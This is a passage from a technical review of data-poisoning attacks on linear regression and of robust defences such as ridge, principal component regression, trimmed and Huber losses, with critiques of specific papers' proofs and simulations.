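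The point (0, 0.316) is perpendicular to the honest sample and has length √λ. It makes ridge about nine times worse than the near-duplicate with δ = 0.01 does, although it is shorter. PCR discards its direction because the honest direction still has the larger singular value. The point (0, 1.1) is slightly longer than the honest sample, so PCR keeps the new direction, discards the only useful one, and does worse than OLS.

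### Corollary 4 and the gap between singular values

Huang and colleagues claim in Corollary 4 that PCR is robust to the added-point attack if the k-th largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, s_k², is much greater than ε. They only sketch a proof, in which they treat PCR as an underparameterized regression on k features and argue that a weak attack barely changes the smallest eigenvalue of that regression. They add that the same reasoning covers ridge for this particular attack.

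Interlacing guarantees a finite limit on the damage whenever s_k > 0, so the eigenvalue condition is only needed to make the damage small. (As with Proposition 3, that condition should compare the eigenvalue with ε², not ε.) If the k principal directions stayed fixed, PCR would be OLS on k features, and one point could move its coefficients by at most |e|/(2s_k), so a large s_k would be enough. But the directions can move, and the sketch does not deal with this.

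A counterexample shows that the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues matters. Suppose there are 100 samples (1, 0) with label 1 and 99 samples (0, 1) with label 0, and the true coefficients are (1, 0). The eigenvalues of XᵀX are 100 and 99. PCR with k = 1 keeps the first direction and recovers the coefficients exactly. The attacker adds the point (0, 1.1) with its true label, 0. The second eigenvalue rises to 100.21, PCR switches to the second direction, and all its coefficients become zero. The excess risk goes from 0 to 1, although the k-th eigenvalue was about 90 times ε. OLS still recovers the coefficients exactly. Appending features that are always zero makes the example overparameterized without changing the numbers.

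The missing condition is a gap between s_k and s_{k+1}. Let ρ be the length of the added point. If ρ² is smaller than s_k² − s_{k+1}², a standard result on eigenvectors (the sin 2θ theorem of Davis and Kahan) implies that the largest angle φ between the old and new principal subspaces satisfies

φ ≤ ½ arcsin(ρ²/(s_k² − s_{k+1}²)).

*Adversarial Principal Component Analysis*, by Pimentel-Alarcón, Biswas and Solís-Lemus, derives the exact worst case for data of rank k, where s_{k+1} = 0. Their expression for it simplifies to exactly this bound. The worst point has one component along the weakest kept direction and one perpendicular to the data. It tilts the subspace by about 7 degrees if ρ = s_k/2 and by 0.3 degrees if ρ = s_k/10. A perpendicular point longer than s_k replaces the weakest direction entirely.

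Corollary 4 is therefore reasonable for data with a wide gap after the k-th singular value, the usual setting for principal component analysis (PCA). If the effective rank is well below n and the population gap is fixed, s_k² − s_{k+1}² grows in proportion to n, so the tilt from a single capped point shrinks like 1/n.

Huang and colleagues anticipate attacks on PCR that tie the label to low-variance directions. They argue that the poisoned point must lie outside the principal subspace and have a length that grows with n, so it would show up as an outlier. But its length makes it stand out only if the total variance of the features is much smaller than n times the population gap c_k − c_{k+1}, which the assumption of a low effective rank makes plausible. With 1,000 samples and a gap of 1, for example, the attacker needs a length of about √1,000, or 32, but an ordinary sample with 1,000 features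 of unit variance is about that long too. The attacker can also spread the attack over many shorter points. Ten points of length 10 in the same direction add as much to XᵀX as one point of length 32.

### Editing the data to move the principal directions

An attacker who can edit existing rows needs a smaller change. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, Li, Lai and Cui (2019) study an attacker who sees the whole data matrix and can make any change to it with Frobenius norm at most η. The attacker tries to maximize the largest angle between the original and modified principal subspaces. The paper solves this non-convex problem exactly.

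For data of rank k, the best rank-one change achieves an angle of arcsin(η/s_k), and 90 degrees once η exceeds s_k. A budget of s_k/2 thus tilts the subspace by 30 degrees, compared with 7 degrees for an added point of the same size. If the data have more than k nonzero singular values, a rank-one change reaches 90 degrees at

η = s_k − s_{k+1},

because raising s_{k+1} by that amount closes the gap. An unrestricted change needs only (s_k − s_{k+1})/√2, since the attacker can lower s_k and raise s_{k+1} at the same time, each by half the gap. With s_k = 10 and s_{k+1} = 9, the required budgets are 1 for a rank-one edit and 0.71 for an unrestricted edit. An added point would need a length of √19, about 4.4.

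In simulations with five features and five samples, the optimal edits moved the subspace further than the best of 100,000 random changes of the same size. Li and colleagues also tested the effect on PCR by predicting octane ratings from the light absorption of 60 gasoline samples at 401 wavelengths. They trained on 80% of the samples with k = 4. As the budget grew, the fit worsened on both training and test data, even though the attacker did not change the labels. Under the unrestricted attack, the fit dropped sharply at η = (s₄ − s₅)/√2, as predicted.

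A 90-degree tilt can cost PCR a useful direction, but it need not produce huge coefficients. For that, the attacker has to make the k-th singular value itself very small, which means shrinking s_k and every singular value after it. The budget required is close to

√(s_k² + s_{k+1}² + … + s_r²),

where r is the rank of X. With such a budget, the coefficients can grow without limit even if k is fixed. OLS is cheaper to break, because the attacker only has to shrink its smallest nonzero singular value.

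Ridge stays bounded even when the attacker edits the features of honest samples. Suppose the attacker in the two-dimensional example adds no samples but changes the honest one from (1, 0) to (0.001, 0), leaving its label at 1. OLS and PCR with k = 1 both return a first coefficient of 1,000, with an excess risk of 998,001. Ridge with λ = 0.1 returns about 0.01, with an excess risk of 0.98, and its coefficient can't exceed 1.58 whatever value the attacker gives the feature.

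### Robust principal component regression

One response to these attacks is to estimate the principal directions from only part of the data. In *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2016) consider an attacker who knows the full algorithm and adds n₁ rows to n honest rows whose true features have rank k. Their method first searches for the n rows that a k-dimensional subspace fits best, and takes that subspace as its estimate. It then projects all rows onto the subspace and fits a regression that minimizes the sum of the n smallest squared residuals. They call this second step trimmed principal component regression.

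When the features contain no noise, they find the exact condition under which any method can recover the subspace reliably. Let M be the largest number of honest rows that fit into a subspace of dimension k − 1. Recovery is possible if and only if

n₁ + M < n.

If the condition fails, the attacker can take those M rows and add n₁ rows in a new direction. The resulting false subspace fits at least as many rows as the true one, and nobody can tell which rows are honest. The condition is mild if many honest rows vary along every direction. But if only 3 of 100 honest rows vary along some direction, then M is at least 97 and the attacker needs to add only 3 rows.

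Their extension to noisy features is less convincing. They claim exact recovery if every wrong subspace, fitted to any n − n₁ honest rows, leaves a larger residual than the true subspace leaves on all n rows. This condition never holds once the features contain noise, because a wrong subspace may differ from the true one by a tiny rotation, and leaving out rows can only reduce the residual. One can then hope only for approximate recovery, which the theorem does not cover.

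For the regression step, Liu and colleagues bound the expected squared prediction error by

4σ²(1 + 1/√(1 − n₁/n))²

times a logarithmic factor that depends on the desired confidence. Unlike the bounds for ridge and ordinary PCR, this one does not grow with the size of the added labels, because the method can drop rows with large residuals. Such a guarantee requires the honest rows that survive the trimming to vary in all k directions.

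The exact search takes exponential time, so Liu and colleagues use a faster procedure that alternates between fitting the model and choosing which rows to keep. It converges, but not necessarily to the best solution. In tests on noise-free synthetic data with 400 rows, 400 features and true rank 10, it identified every poisoned row when there were up to 150 of them, as long as k was at least the true rank and the number of rows to keep was at most the number of honest rows. Trimmed PCR predicted nearly as well as a regression on the clean data alone.

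This defense targets added rows. It would be less effective against the edits Li and colleagues describe, because their optimal edit typically changes almost every sample a little, leaving no clean subset of rows to find.

### Settings that remove the protection

The ridge bound on excess risk grows like 1/λ, so a very small λ gives little protection. In the two-dimensional example with small λ, the worst near-duplicate has δ close to √(2λ) and causes an excess risk of about 1/(8λ), which is 125,000 for λ = 10⁻⁶. The choice of λ matters even more if the user bases it on poisoned data, which a later section examines.

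PCR loses its protection if k exceeds the rank of the clean data. With k = 2 in the example, PCR is identical to OLS, so its error is also unlimited. Huang and colleagues warn that even when k does not exceed that rank, attacks become much more powerful if the user picks a k large enough to include low-variance components.

Tuning for accuracy does not reliably prevent this. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (Green and Romanov, 2024) analyzes clean data in which a few high-variance directions carry the entire signal. The best choice may be to keep a few sample components, an intermediate fraction, or all of them, which amounts to OLS. It depends on the noise, the sample size and the strength of those directions, because sample directions can be poor estimates of the true ones when p is comparable to n. If the variance along a true direction is below a threshold,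 the leading sample components are almost perpendicular to it, and keeping only those components discards the signal.

Projecting the features does not help by itself either. Some methods multiply each feature vector by a random matrix Πᵀ to obtain m new features, and then run OLS on those. Huang and colleagues note that such methods remain vulnerable when m > n unless the user adds regularization. We can see why by writing the added point as x₀ = Xᵀw + r, where r is its off-span part. The projected point is

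Πᵀx₀ = (XΠ)ᵀw + Πᵀr.

The first term lies in the span of the projected training data, so the squared distance of the projected point from that span is at most ‖Π‖²h, which goes to zero as h does. Here ‖Π‖ is the largest singular value of Π and h = ‖r‖². The attacker does not need to know Π. If m ≤ n and XΠ has full column rank, the earlier bound for p ≤ n applies to the projected data, but that bound is weak when m is close to n.

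### Early stopping and numerical cut-offs

Software may limit the damage even when the user asks for plain least squares. One way this happens is through early stopping. Suppose that gradient descent on half the summed squared error starts from zero, and let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For small steps, the fit multiplies each label component uᵢᵀY by

(1 − exp(−t·sᵢ²))/sᵢ.

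For large singular values sᵢ, this factor quickly approaches the OLS factor 1/sᵢ, but for very small ones it is about t·sᵢ, which is close to zero. Its maximum over all sᵢ is about 0.64√t, so ‖β̂‖ ≤ 0.64√t·‖Y‖ for any feature matrix. With t = 1/λ, this bound is only slightly weaker than the ridge bound of 0.5‖Y‖/√λ.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, stopped at time t = 1/λ, has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge with penalty λ. This holds for any features, including ones an attacker has chosen, as long as the labels still follow the linear model. The norm bound applies even when the labels are false.

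In the two-dimensional example with δ = 0.01, gradient descent with step size 0.5 has an excess risk of about 0.25 after 20 steps. The excess risk rises to about 4,000 after 40,000 steps and eventually approaches 10,000. Training until the error on the poisoned training set vanishes therefore removes the protection that early stopping provides.

The numerical cut-off for tiny singular values also regularizes, because it turns OLS into PCR with a k that depends on the data. By default, the least-squares routine in the Python library NumPy drops a singular value if its ratio to the largest one is below the machine precision (about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double precision) times the larger dimension of the matrix. For 101 samples and 200 features, this threshold is 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The cut-off guards against rounding errors but gives little protection against attackers. In the example, a point with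 δ = 10⁻¹² passes it and produces an excess risk of about 10²⁴.

A user can set a higher cut-off, so that the routine drops every singular value below a fraction q of the largest one. Then ‖β̃‖ ≤ ‖Ỹ‖/(q·s₁) after any added-point attack, because an added row cannot lower s₁. With q = 0.01, the worst near-duplicate in the example has δ of about 0.02 and an excess risk of about 2,500. With q = 0.1, the excess risk is at most about 25. However, an added point with a large norm can raise the largest singular value, and therefore the cut-off, enough that the routine drops directions that carry real signal.

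## Statistical theory of corrupted labels with untouched features

An attacker who can change labels but not features cannot shrink sₙ, the smallest singular value of the feature matrix X. A label change Δ moves the OLS coefficients by at most ‖Δ‖/sₙ.

If the features are independent standard Gaussians and the attacker chooses Δ without looking at them, the expected excess risk rises by exactly ‖Δ‖²/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1, and by ‖Δ‖²p/(n(n − p − 1)) when p < n − 1. The table shows the effect of adding 10 to one of 64 labels.

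| Features p | Increase in expected excess risk |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 31 |
| 70 | 20 |
| 128 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 |

The damage peaks near p = n for the same reason the double-descent curve does. With 256 features, the increase is only 100/191, or about 0.5.

Seeing the features helps the attacker somewhat. With 256 features, corrupting the best single label increases the excess risk by about 0.7 instead of 0.52. Spreading the same budget over all 64 labels in proportion to uₙ, the singular vector for the smallest singular value sₙ, increases it by ‖Δ‖²/sₙ², which is about 1.6 because sₙ is close to √p − √n = 8. At p = n, sₙ is typically of order 1/√n, here 1/8, and the same budget can add thousands to the excess risk.

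Ridge regression reduces this damage only if λ is comparable to the squared singular values that cause it. With 256 features, λ = 1 leaves the average increase at about 0.51, and λ = 64 lowers it to 0.27. With 70 features, λ = 64 lowers the increase from 20 to about 0.28 but raises the squared bias from 0.09‖β‖² to 0.46‖β‖².

### Gaussian features and arbitrary label errors

*On the robustness of the minimum ℓ2 interpolator* (Chinot and Lerasle, 2020) proves a bound for minimum-norm OLS with labels Y = Xβ + ξ, where ξ contains both noise and corruption. The bound holds for any ξ, including one that is fixed, heavy-tailed, or chosen by an attacker who has seen X. It requires the rows of X to be independent Gaussian vectors with covariance C, and p to be at least n.

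Let c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of C, and let r_k = c_k + c_{k+1} + … + c_p be the total variance from the k-th direction onward. Then

excess risk ≤ K·max(‖β‖²·r_{an}/n, ‖ξ‖²/n),

except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n. K and a are constants that do not depend on n, p or C. The second term is the average squared label error. The first is the price of estimating the signal from too few samples, and it is small if little variance remains beyond the first an directions.

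Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ b·n·c_k, where b is another constant. The bound requires eigenvalues for which k\* is at most a small multiple of n. Outside a limited number of leading directions, the variance must therefore be spread over many more than n directions, with none dominant.

If all eigenvalues are equal, the condition holds once p ≥ bn, but the first term is then about ‖β‖²p/n, which is larger than the excess risk ‖β‖² of always predicting zero. The bound is more useful when most of the variance lies in a few directions. Chinot and Lerasle give the example c_k = exp(−k/τ) + δ, with p proportional to n and both δ and τ/n small. The first term is then of order δ‖β‖², plus an exponentially small remainder.

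Their proof starts from an inequality that holds for any X of rank n:

‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ ‖β‖ + ‖ξ‖/sₙ.

The term ‖β‖ bounds the part of the signal outside the span, and ‖ξ‖/sₙ bounds the amplified label errors. For Gaussian features, sₙ ≥ √r_{k\*}/4 with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ⁿ, because the many low-variance directions keep the training rows from becoming nearly dependent.

The third step uses the exact fit. Since xᵢᵀβ̂ = yᵢ for every training sample, xᵢᵀ(β̂ − β) equals ξᵢ, and the average of its square over the training samples is ‖ξ‖²/n. This result must then be extended from training features to fresh ones. With high probability, every vector v within the length limit from the earlier steps either has a small population error vᵀCv or has a training average of (xᵢᵀv)² that is at least half of vᵀCv. Applying this to v = β̂ − β gives the two terms of the bound.

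Chinot and Lerasle also prove a lower bound for errors that are independent of the features, when the signal is weak enough that ‖β‖² ≤ ‖ξ‖²/r_{k\*}. The excess risk is then at least a constant times ‖ξ‖²/max(n, k̄), where k̄ is the index beyond which only a small fixed fraction of r_{k\*} remains. (The paper prints min(n, k̄), but its proof gives max(n, k̄).) If k̄ is at most proportional to n, the upper and lower bounds match up to constants, so tailoring the label errors to the features raises the excess risk by at most a constant factor. The bounds do not match when the eigenvalues are equal and p is much larger than n, where the exact formula above gives an increase far below ‖ξ‖²/n.

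### Other norms and the value of regularization

Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, extend the theory to exact fits that minimize other norms, such as basis pursuit, which picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Suppose that only m coefficients of β are nonzero, that m·log(p/n) is small compared with n, and that p exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. For Gaussian features without extreme correlations, the excess risk of basis pursuit is then at most a constant times ‖ξ‖²/n. This bound has no signal term, so basis pursuit recovers β exactly if the labels are correct. They obtain similar results for coefficients that are zero in whole groups and for low-rank matrices. Their theorem reproduces Chinot and Lerasle's bound for the Euclidean norm, and they think the signal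 term in that bound is probably unavoidable.

The same kind of bound holds for fits that minimize the mean squared error plus 2μ times the norm. The penalty only increases the bound. For the lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients, it adds a term of order mμ², so the guarantee is best when μ is close to zero.

No method can improve on the order ‖ξ‖²/n against worst-case errors. If the true coefficients are b and all labels are correct, the data are identical to those produced when the true coefficients are zero and the attacker adds xᵢᵀb to each label. Any method must then be wrong by at least half the distance between b and zero in one of the two cases. Regularization therefore gains at most a constant factor against the worst label errors, provided p is sufficiently larger than n. Near p = n these theorems do not apply, and ridge can gain a great deal, as the example with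 70 features shows.

Regularization helps much more against random noise than against an attacker. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of the features, a well-tuned lasso has an excess risk of order σ²m·log(p/m)/n, whereas the upper bound for basis pursuit is of order σ². With m = 10 nonzero coefficients, n = 1,000 samples and p = 10,000 features, the lasso rate is about 0.07σ², ignoring constants. Chinot and colleagues cite a lower bound for basis pursuit of order σ²/log(p/n), about 0.4σ² here, so a gap remains even if their upper bound is too pessimistic. The penalty that achieves this gain is larger than the one that gives the best guarantee against an attacker.

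### Features the attacker chooses

These results are consistent with the unlimited damage that one added point can do. The inequality with ‖ξ‖/sₙ still holds for the poisoned data, but the lower bound on the smallest singular value does not, because it assumes every row is drawn at random. An added row close to the span makes that singular value tiny, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

Random features that meet the theorems' conditions almost never produce such a row. Both sets of theorems allow for exceptions with exponentially small probability, but an attacker who chooses x₀ can create one deliberately. The robustness in both papers' titles refers only to bad labels on honestly sampled features.

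### One very large label and the breakdown point

OLS, ridge and PCR are all linear in the labels, so an unbounded error in a single label can raise the excess risk of any of them without limit. In the Gaussian example with 256 features, an error of 1,000 in one label raises the expected excess risk by about 5,200 for OLS and 2,700 for ridge with λ = 64.

The breakdown point measures this weakness, and for OLS it is 1/n. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) illustrates it by comparing the mean, whose breakdown point is also 1/n, with the median, which withstands bad observations until they make up about half of the data.

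Shin and Park (2026), in *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit*, distinguish a regression estimator's breakdown point when an attacker may replace whole samples from its breakdown point when the attacker may replace only labels. Ridge has a breakdown point of 1/n in both cases. If the attacker may replace only features, however, ridge never breaks down, because its coefficients cannot exceed ‖Y‖/(2√λ) for any X. Minimum-norm OLS can break down when the attacker changes one sample's features. Ridge can therefore have a breakdown point of 1/n and still resist the attack of Huang and colleagues, who cap the label.

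### Huber and trimmed losses

A robust loss limits the influence of large residuals, which a penalty on the coefficients does not do. The Huber loss of a residual r is

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ a, and a|r| − a²/2 otherwise.

It is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so its slope never exceeds a. Consider the fit that minimizes 2Σρ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ) + λ‖β‖², which turns into ridge regression as a grows. At the minimum,

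λβ̂ = Σψ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂)xᵢ,

where ψ(r) is the residual cut off at ±a. Changing one label, by any amount, alters that sample's term by at most 2a‖xᵢ‖ at given coefficients. Because the penalty makes the objective strongly convex, the coefficients then move by at most 2a‖xᵢ‖/λ. In the Gaussian example, ‖xᵢ‖ is about 16. With a = 1 and λ = 64, one false label moves the coefficients by at most about 0.5 and raises the square root of the excess risk by no more than that, whether the label is wrong by 10 or by a million.

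Huber regression still needs the penalty. When p > n, an exact fit makes every residual zero, which minimizes both the Huber loss and the squared loss. As λ goes to zero, the penalized Huber fit therefore approaches the same minimum-norm solution as OLS and loses its protection. High-breakdown methods designed for p < n can fail even before p reaches n. Shin and Park found that their initial robust fit collapsed without warning at large p/n, but worked again after they screened out most of the features.

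Huber regression also fails if the attacker can make both the features and the label of a sample arbitrarily large. Zuo (2023) proves in *Robust penalized least squares of depth trimmed residuals regression for high-dimensional data* that penalized regressions with an unbounded loss, such as the Huber loss, have a breakdown point of 1/n when whole samples can be corrupted. The attacker can give one sample features tv and label tM, where v is a unit vector. As t grows, the loss on this sample becomes very large unless vᵀβ is close to M, and the attacker can make M as large as they like.

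Trimming, which Liu and colleagues combined with PCR, goes further. In *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) minimize the sum of the h smallest squared residuals plus hλ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. They show that the breakdown point for whole samples is (n − h + 1)/n, regardless of the number of features. The coefficients stay bounded when the attacker replaces at most n − h samples, because at least h honest ones remain. Let M be the largest absolute value among the honest labels. Setting all coefficients to zero gives an objective of at most hM², so the minimum is no larger, and the absolute coefficients of the best fit sum to at most M²/λ. The same argument works for a ridge penalty.

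The table compares the methods for one added point, with λ > 0 fixed, k at most the rank of the clean data, and h at most the number of honest samples.

| Method | Any label, capped features | Any features, capped label | Any label and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS, p > n | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Ridge or PCR | No limit | Finite damage | No limit |
| Huber loss with ridge penalty | Finite damage | Finite damage | No limit |
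| Trimmed squares with ridge penalty | Finite damage | Finite damage | Finite damage |

Alfons and colleagues recommend keeping 75% of the samples, which gives a breakdown point of about 25%. Finding the best subset is a non-convex problem, so they run an alternating search like that of Liu and colleagues from 500 random starts and keep the best result. The poisoning defence TRIM uses a similar idea. On cancer data with 59 samples and 22,283 features, their method predicted better than the ordinary lasso.

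A high breakdown point does not guarantee accuracy. An estimator that always returns zero never breaks down, and the limit M²/λ is large when λ is small. Alfons and colleagues advise against choosing h below n/2. That choice produces a breakdown point above 50%, but the attacker's samples could then outnumber the honest ones.

### Accuracy when a share of the labels is false

More informative results bound the error of a robust fit when a share α of the labels is false. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study independent Gaussian features of unit variance and an attacker who corrupts labels after seeing the features. For median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, they prove a coefficient error of order

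σ(√(p/n) + α),

as long as p/n and α are small. The size of the false labels does not appear. If p/n = 0.01 and 5% of the labels are wrong by 100σ, the average squared label error is about 500σ², but the excess risk of median regression is of order 0.02σ².

Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that when α is larger than √(p/n), the best possible method lowers the error from order σα to roughly σα/√log(nα²/p). It relies on samples with large features, where a false label distorts the estimated slope less. This works only because the features are clean. Their method takes too long to compute in high dimensions, and they give strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on the order σα. If the attacker can also corrupt features, the error of median regression can be arbitrarily large, even with a single feature.

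Those results require many more samples than features. For p > n, comparable guarantees exist if β has only m nonzero coefficients. *RobustLDS* (2026) reports a 2019 theorem by Dalalyan and Thompson on Huber regression with a lasso penalty. If an attacker corrupts the labels and the covariance of the features meets certain conditions, the error is at most √(m/n) + α, up to logarithmic factors. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) analyzes a related method and compares corruption at random positions with corruption at positions the attacker chooses. Letting the attacker choose adds a factor of √log(n/o) to the error bound, where o is the number of false labels. With 5% false labels, that factor is about 1.7.

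Very large label errors can also come from nature. Agiropoulos (2026), in *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy*, considers noise with a finite mean but infinite variance, while p/n approaches a constant. The risk of ridge with a fixed penalty per sample then diverges as the data set grows, whereas the risk of penalized Huber regression stays bounded. What matters is that the slope of the loss is bounded. (The paper describes such losses as growing at least linearly, but the squared loss does that too.)

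Robust losses are not better on every measure. In simulations with sparse coefficients, *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) found that Huber regression with a lasso penalty handled label outliers best under normal noise, but selected many irrelevant features when outliers were present. *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) calculates the exact errors of ridge-penalized squared, absolute and Huber losses for Gaussian features, with n/p fixed. If the user tunes each method to predict data that contain the same outliers, the Huber loss does no better than the squared loss in a range of settings.

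Vilucchio and colleagues also show that tuning on contaminated data can bias a robust fit. In their main example, a share α of the labels is noise unrelated to the features. The best linear predictor of such data is (1 − α)β rather than β, so tuning for accuracy on a contaminated validation set favors coefficients that are too small. With α = 0.3, using (1 − α)β leaves an excess risk of 0.09‖β‖² on clean data, however many samples there are. To remove this bias, they need either a clean validation set or advance knowledge of the right coefficient norm.

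## Simulations of the added-point attack

Huang and colleagues tested their claim on artificial data with 64 training samples and a varying number of features. One poisoned point made OLS very inaccurate when there were more features than samples, but had little effect on ridge, PCR and a third regularized method.

### The simulated data and the four methods

Huang and colleagues draw the data from a single Gaussian distribution over 513 variables. To build its covariance matrix, they draw a 513 × 513 matrix W of independent standard normal entries, compute WWᵀ, and multiply its 32 largest eigenvalues by 100. One variable is the label, and the first p of the other 512 are the features. Because of the scaling, 32 directions dominate the features when p is well above 32. Each result is an average over 16 trials with 256 test points each.

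The linear model holds exactly for every p, but β and σ² change with p. The noise variance σ² is the part of the label's variance that the first p features don't explain, so it never increases as p grows. Part of any improvement at large p therefore comes from an easier prediction task.

The four methods are OLS, ridge with λ chosen by cross-validation, PCR with k = 32, and a "generative" regression that Huang and colleagues propose. The last one assumes that k hidden variables produce both the features and the label. It looks for an n × k matrix Z of hidden values and a k × p matrix Q that minimize

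‖X − ZQ‖² subject to ZP = Y,

where P is a fixed vector that the user supplies. The fitting alternates between Z and Q, and the resulting coefficients are β̂ = Q⁺P. If P = (1, 0, …, 0), the first hidden variable is simply the label, and the others account for the remaining variation in the features. Without the constraint, the method reduces to PCR. Huang and colleagues took the idea from the physical sciences, where many models have this structure.

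They conjecture that the generative method also limits the damage from their attack, but they prove no bound, and the formula does not obviously imply one. When P = (1, 0, …, 0), the length of β̂ is one over the distance between the first row of Q and the span of its other rows. That distance can be small, which makes β̂ large.

### Accuracy on clean data

With n = 64 and no poisoning, the OLS error peaked near p = 64, while the other methods had no such peak. At larger p, all four methods had nearly the same error, which kept falling as p grew. The generative method failed when p was below 32, because the hidden variables could then reproduce the features without using the labels.

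In a second set of runs, Huang and colleagues fixed p at 128 and varied n. The error of OLS rose as n approached 128 and then fell, so adding honest data increased the error over part of the range. The regularized methods had almost identical errors, which fell steadily as n grew.

### Why principal component regression has no peak

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the risk of PCR on clean Gaussian data. Let c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance C, let d be the effective rank (the total variance divided by c₁), and define

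M = K·c₁·max(√(d/n), d/n, √(t/n)),

where K is a constant and t sets the confidence level. If M < c_k, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

squared bias ≤ ‖β‖²(M + c_{k+1}),

variance ≤ (σ²/n)·k·c₁/(c_k − M).

(The theorem prints t/n as the last term of M, but the inequality behind its proof has √(t/n).)

The quantity M limits how far the sample covariance XᵀX/n can be from C in any direction. Each sample eigenvalue is then within M of its population counterpart, so the smallest one that PCR keeps, s_k²/n, is at least c_k − M. PCR therefore avoids the division by a near-zero number that causes the OLS peak. The bias bound works similarly, because a direction with little variance in the sample cannot have much more in the population.

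The bounds depend on the number of features only through the eigenvalues and the effective rank, so they stay finite at p = n if d is much smaller than n and c_k stays well above zero. In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues gave an example with k eigenvalues close to 1, followed by eigenvalues 1/i² for every i > k. The total variance is then at most k + 1 for any number of features.

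A refined theorem for well-separated eigenvalues puts the variance close to σ²k/n when n is large, which is a cost of σ²/n for each component kept. (The paper has the signs of the error terms in its upper and lower bounds the wrong way round.)

Theorem 1 does not cover the simulation it accompanies, however. The k largest eigenvalues add up to at least k·c_k, so d is at least k·c_k/c₁. Substituting this into the condition M < c_k gives

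n > K²·k·c₁/c_k.

For uncorrelated features with p = n, the largest sample eigenvalue is about four times the true one, so K must be at least about 3. With k = 32, the theorem therefore requires at least 288 samples, but the simulation has only 64.

Adding a feature appends a column to X, which cannot lower any of the leading singular values, so s₃₂ never falls as p increases. At p = 32, PCR with k = 32 is OLS with twice as many samples as features, and its expected variance is (32/31)σ². At p = 64, OLS also divides by the 64th singular value, which is close to zero, but PCR discards it.

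This argument holds for any effective rank. When the effective rank is large, sample eigenvalues tend to exceed the population ones, and dividing by these larger values shrinks the PCR coefficients, which is itself a form of regularization. In *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024) analyze a spiked covariance model, in which a few directions have distinctly higher variance than the rest. They derive the limiting risk in high dimensions and also find that PCR prevents the peak. The refined theorem of Huang and colleagues excludes the standard version of that model, where all the remaining eigenvalues equal 1.

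### The effect of one poisoned point

Huang and colleagues build the poisoned point as in their proof, by adding a little noise to a random combination of the training rows, and rescale it to length ε = 1. They then repeat the runs with n = 64 and different values of p.

OLS was very susceptible to the attack when p > n, while ridge, PCR and the generative method were robust. At large p, the four methods had been almost equally accurate on clean test data, so a user who compared them on such data would have had no reason to avoid OLS.

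The size of the OLS error under attack means little by itself. The damage grows like 1/h, where h is the squared off-span length of the added point and depends on how much noise the attacker adds. Halving a small amount of noise roughly quadruples the damage. Huang and colleagues do not report the amount they used, and a different amount could have made their attacked OLS curve much higher or lower. The average over 16 trials may also be unreliable just above p = n. If the noise is Gaussian, 1/h has an infinite mean when p − n is 1 or 2, so a single trial can dominate the average. The caption calls the attack "arbitrarily successful", but that claim depends on Proposition 2, since a simulation can only produce finite errors.

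If the covariance matrix is exactly as described, each feature has a standard deviation of about 106, and a training row with 128 features has a length of about 1,200. A poisoned point of strength ε = 1 is then about 1/1,200 as long as an honest one.

Such a short point suits an attack on OLS because it is close to zero, and therefore close to the span of the training data. The noise-free part of its construction brings it closer still. With 512 features, the smallest singular value of the clean data is above 200 by a rough calculation, and adding the point creates a new singular value below 1. The label cap of 1 does little to limit the attack. Typical labels are around 100, but the clean model's prediction at such a short point is only about 1/√p, or 0.09 for 128 features, so a label of 1 still conflicts with it.

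The same point does almost no harm to PCR at any position. With 512 features, s₃₂ is about 1,000. A point of length 1 barely tilts the principal directions, and it can move the coefficients by only about |e|/2,000, where e is the gap between the added label and the clean prediction. This raises the root-mean-square prediction error by at most about 0.2|e|, on labels with a standard deviation of 106. Even a point designed against PCR could therefore do little damage under these caps. A harder test would let the attacker add points of the same length as the honest rows.

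Huang and colleagues also ran the attack only with k = 32, the number of dominant directions they had built into the data. A user with real data would have to estimate that number, and an estimate above 64 would remove the protection whenever p exceeds 64.

### Cross-validation under this attack

Ridge's robustness depends on the λ that cross-validation selects. Cross-validation on the poisoned data may give some warning of the damage but cannot measure its full extent.

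Suppose x₀ nearly equals Σwᵢxᵢ, a combination of the training rows. Leaving out honest row i removes one term of that combination, so x₀ is no longer close to the span of the remaining rows. For OLS, the prediction error at the omitted row tends to |e/wᵢ| as h goes to zero, whereas the true risk goes to infinity. In the two-dimensional example with the near-duplicates (1, 0) and (1, δ), the leave-one-out error is 1 for every δ, but the excess risk at δ = 0.01 is 10,000.

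In the simulation, the weights wᵢ are tiny because the poisoned point is so short. With 128 features and an added label of 1, a typical leave-one-out error for OLS would be in the thousands, far larger than the labels. A user who cross-validates would then avoid a very small λ. A longer poisoned point has larger weights, so the leave-one-out errors would give a weaker warning for the same residual e.

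### Other projection methods

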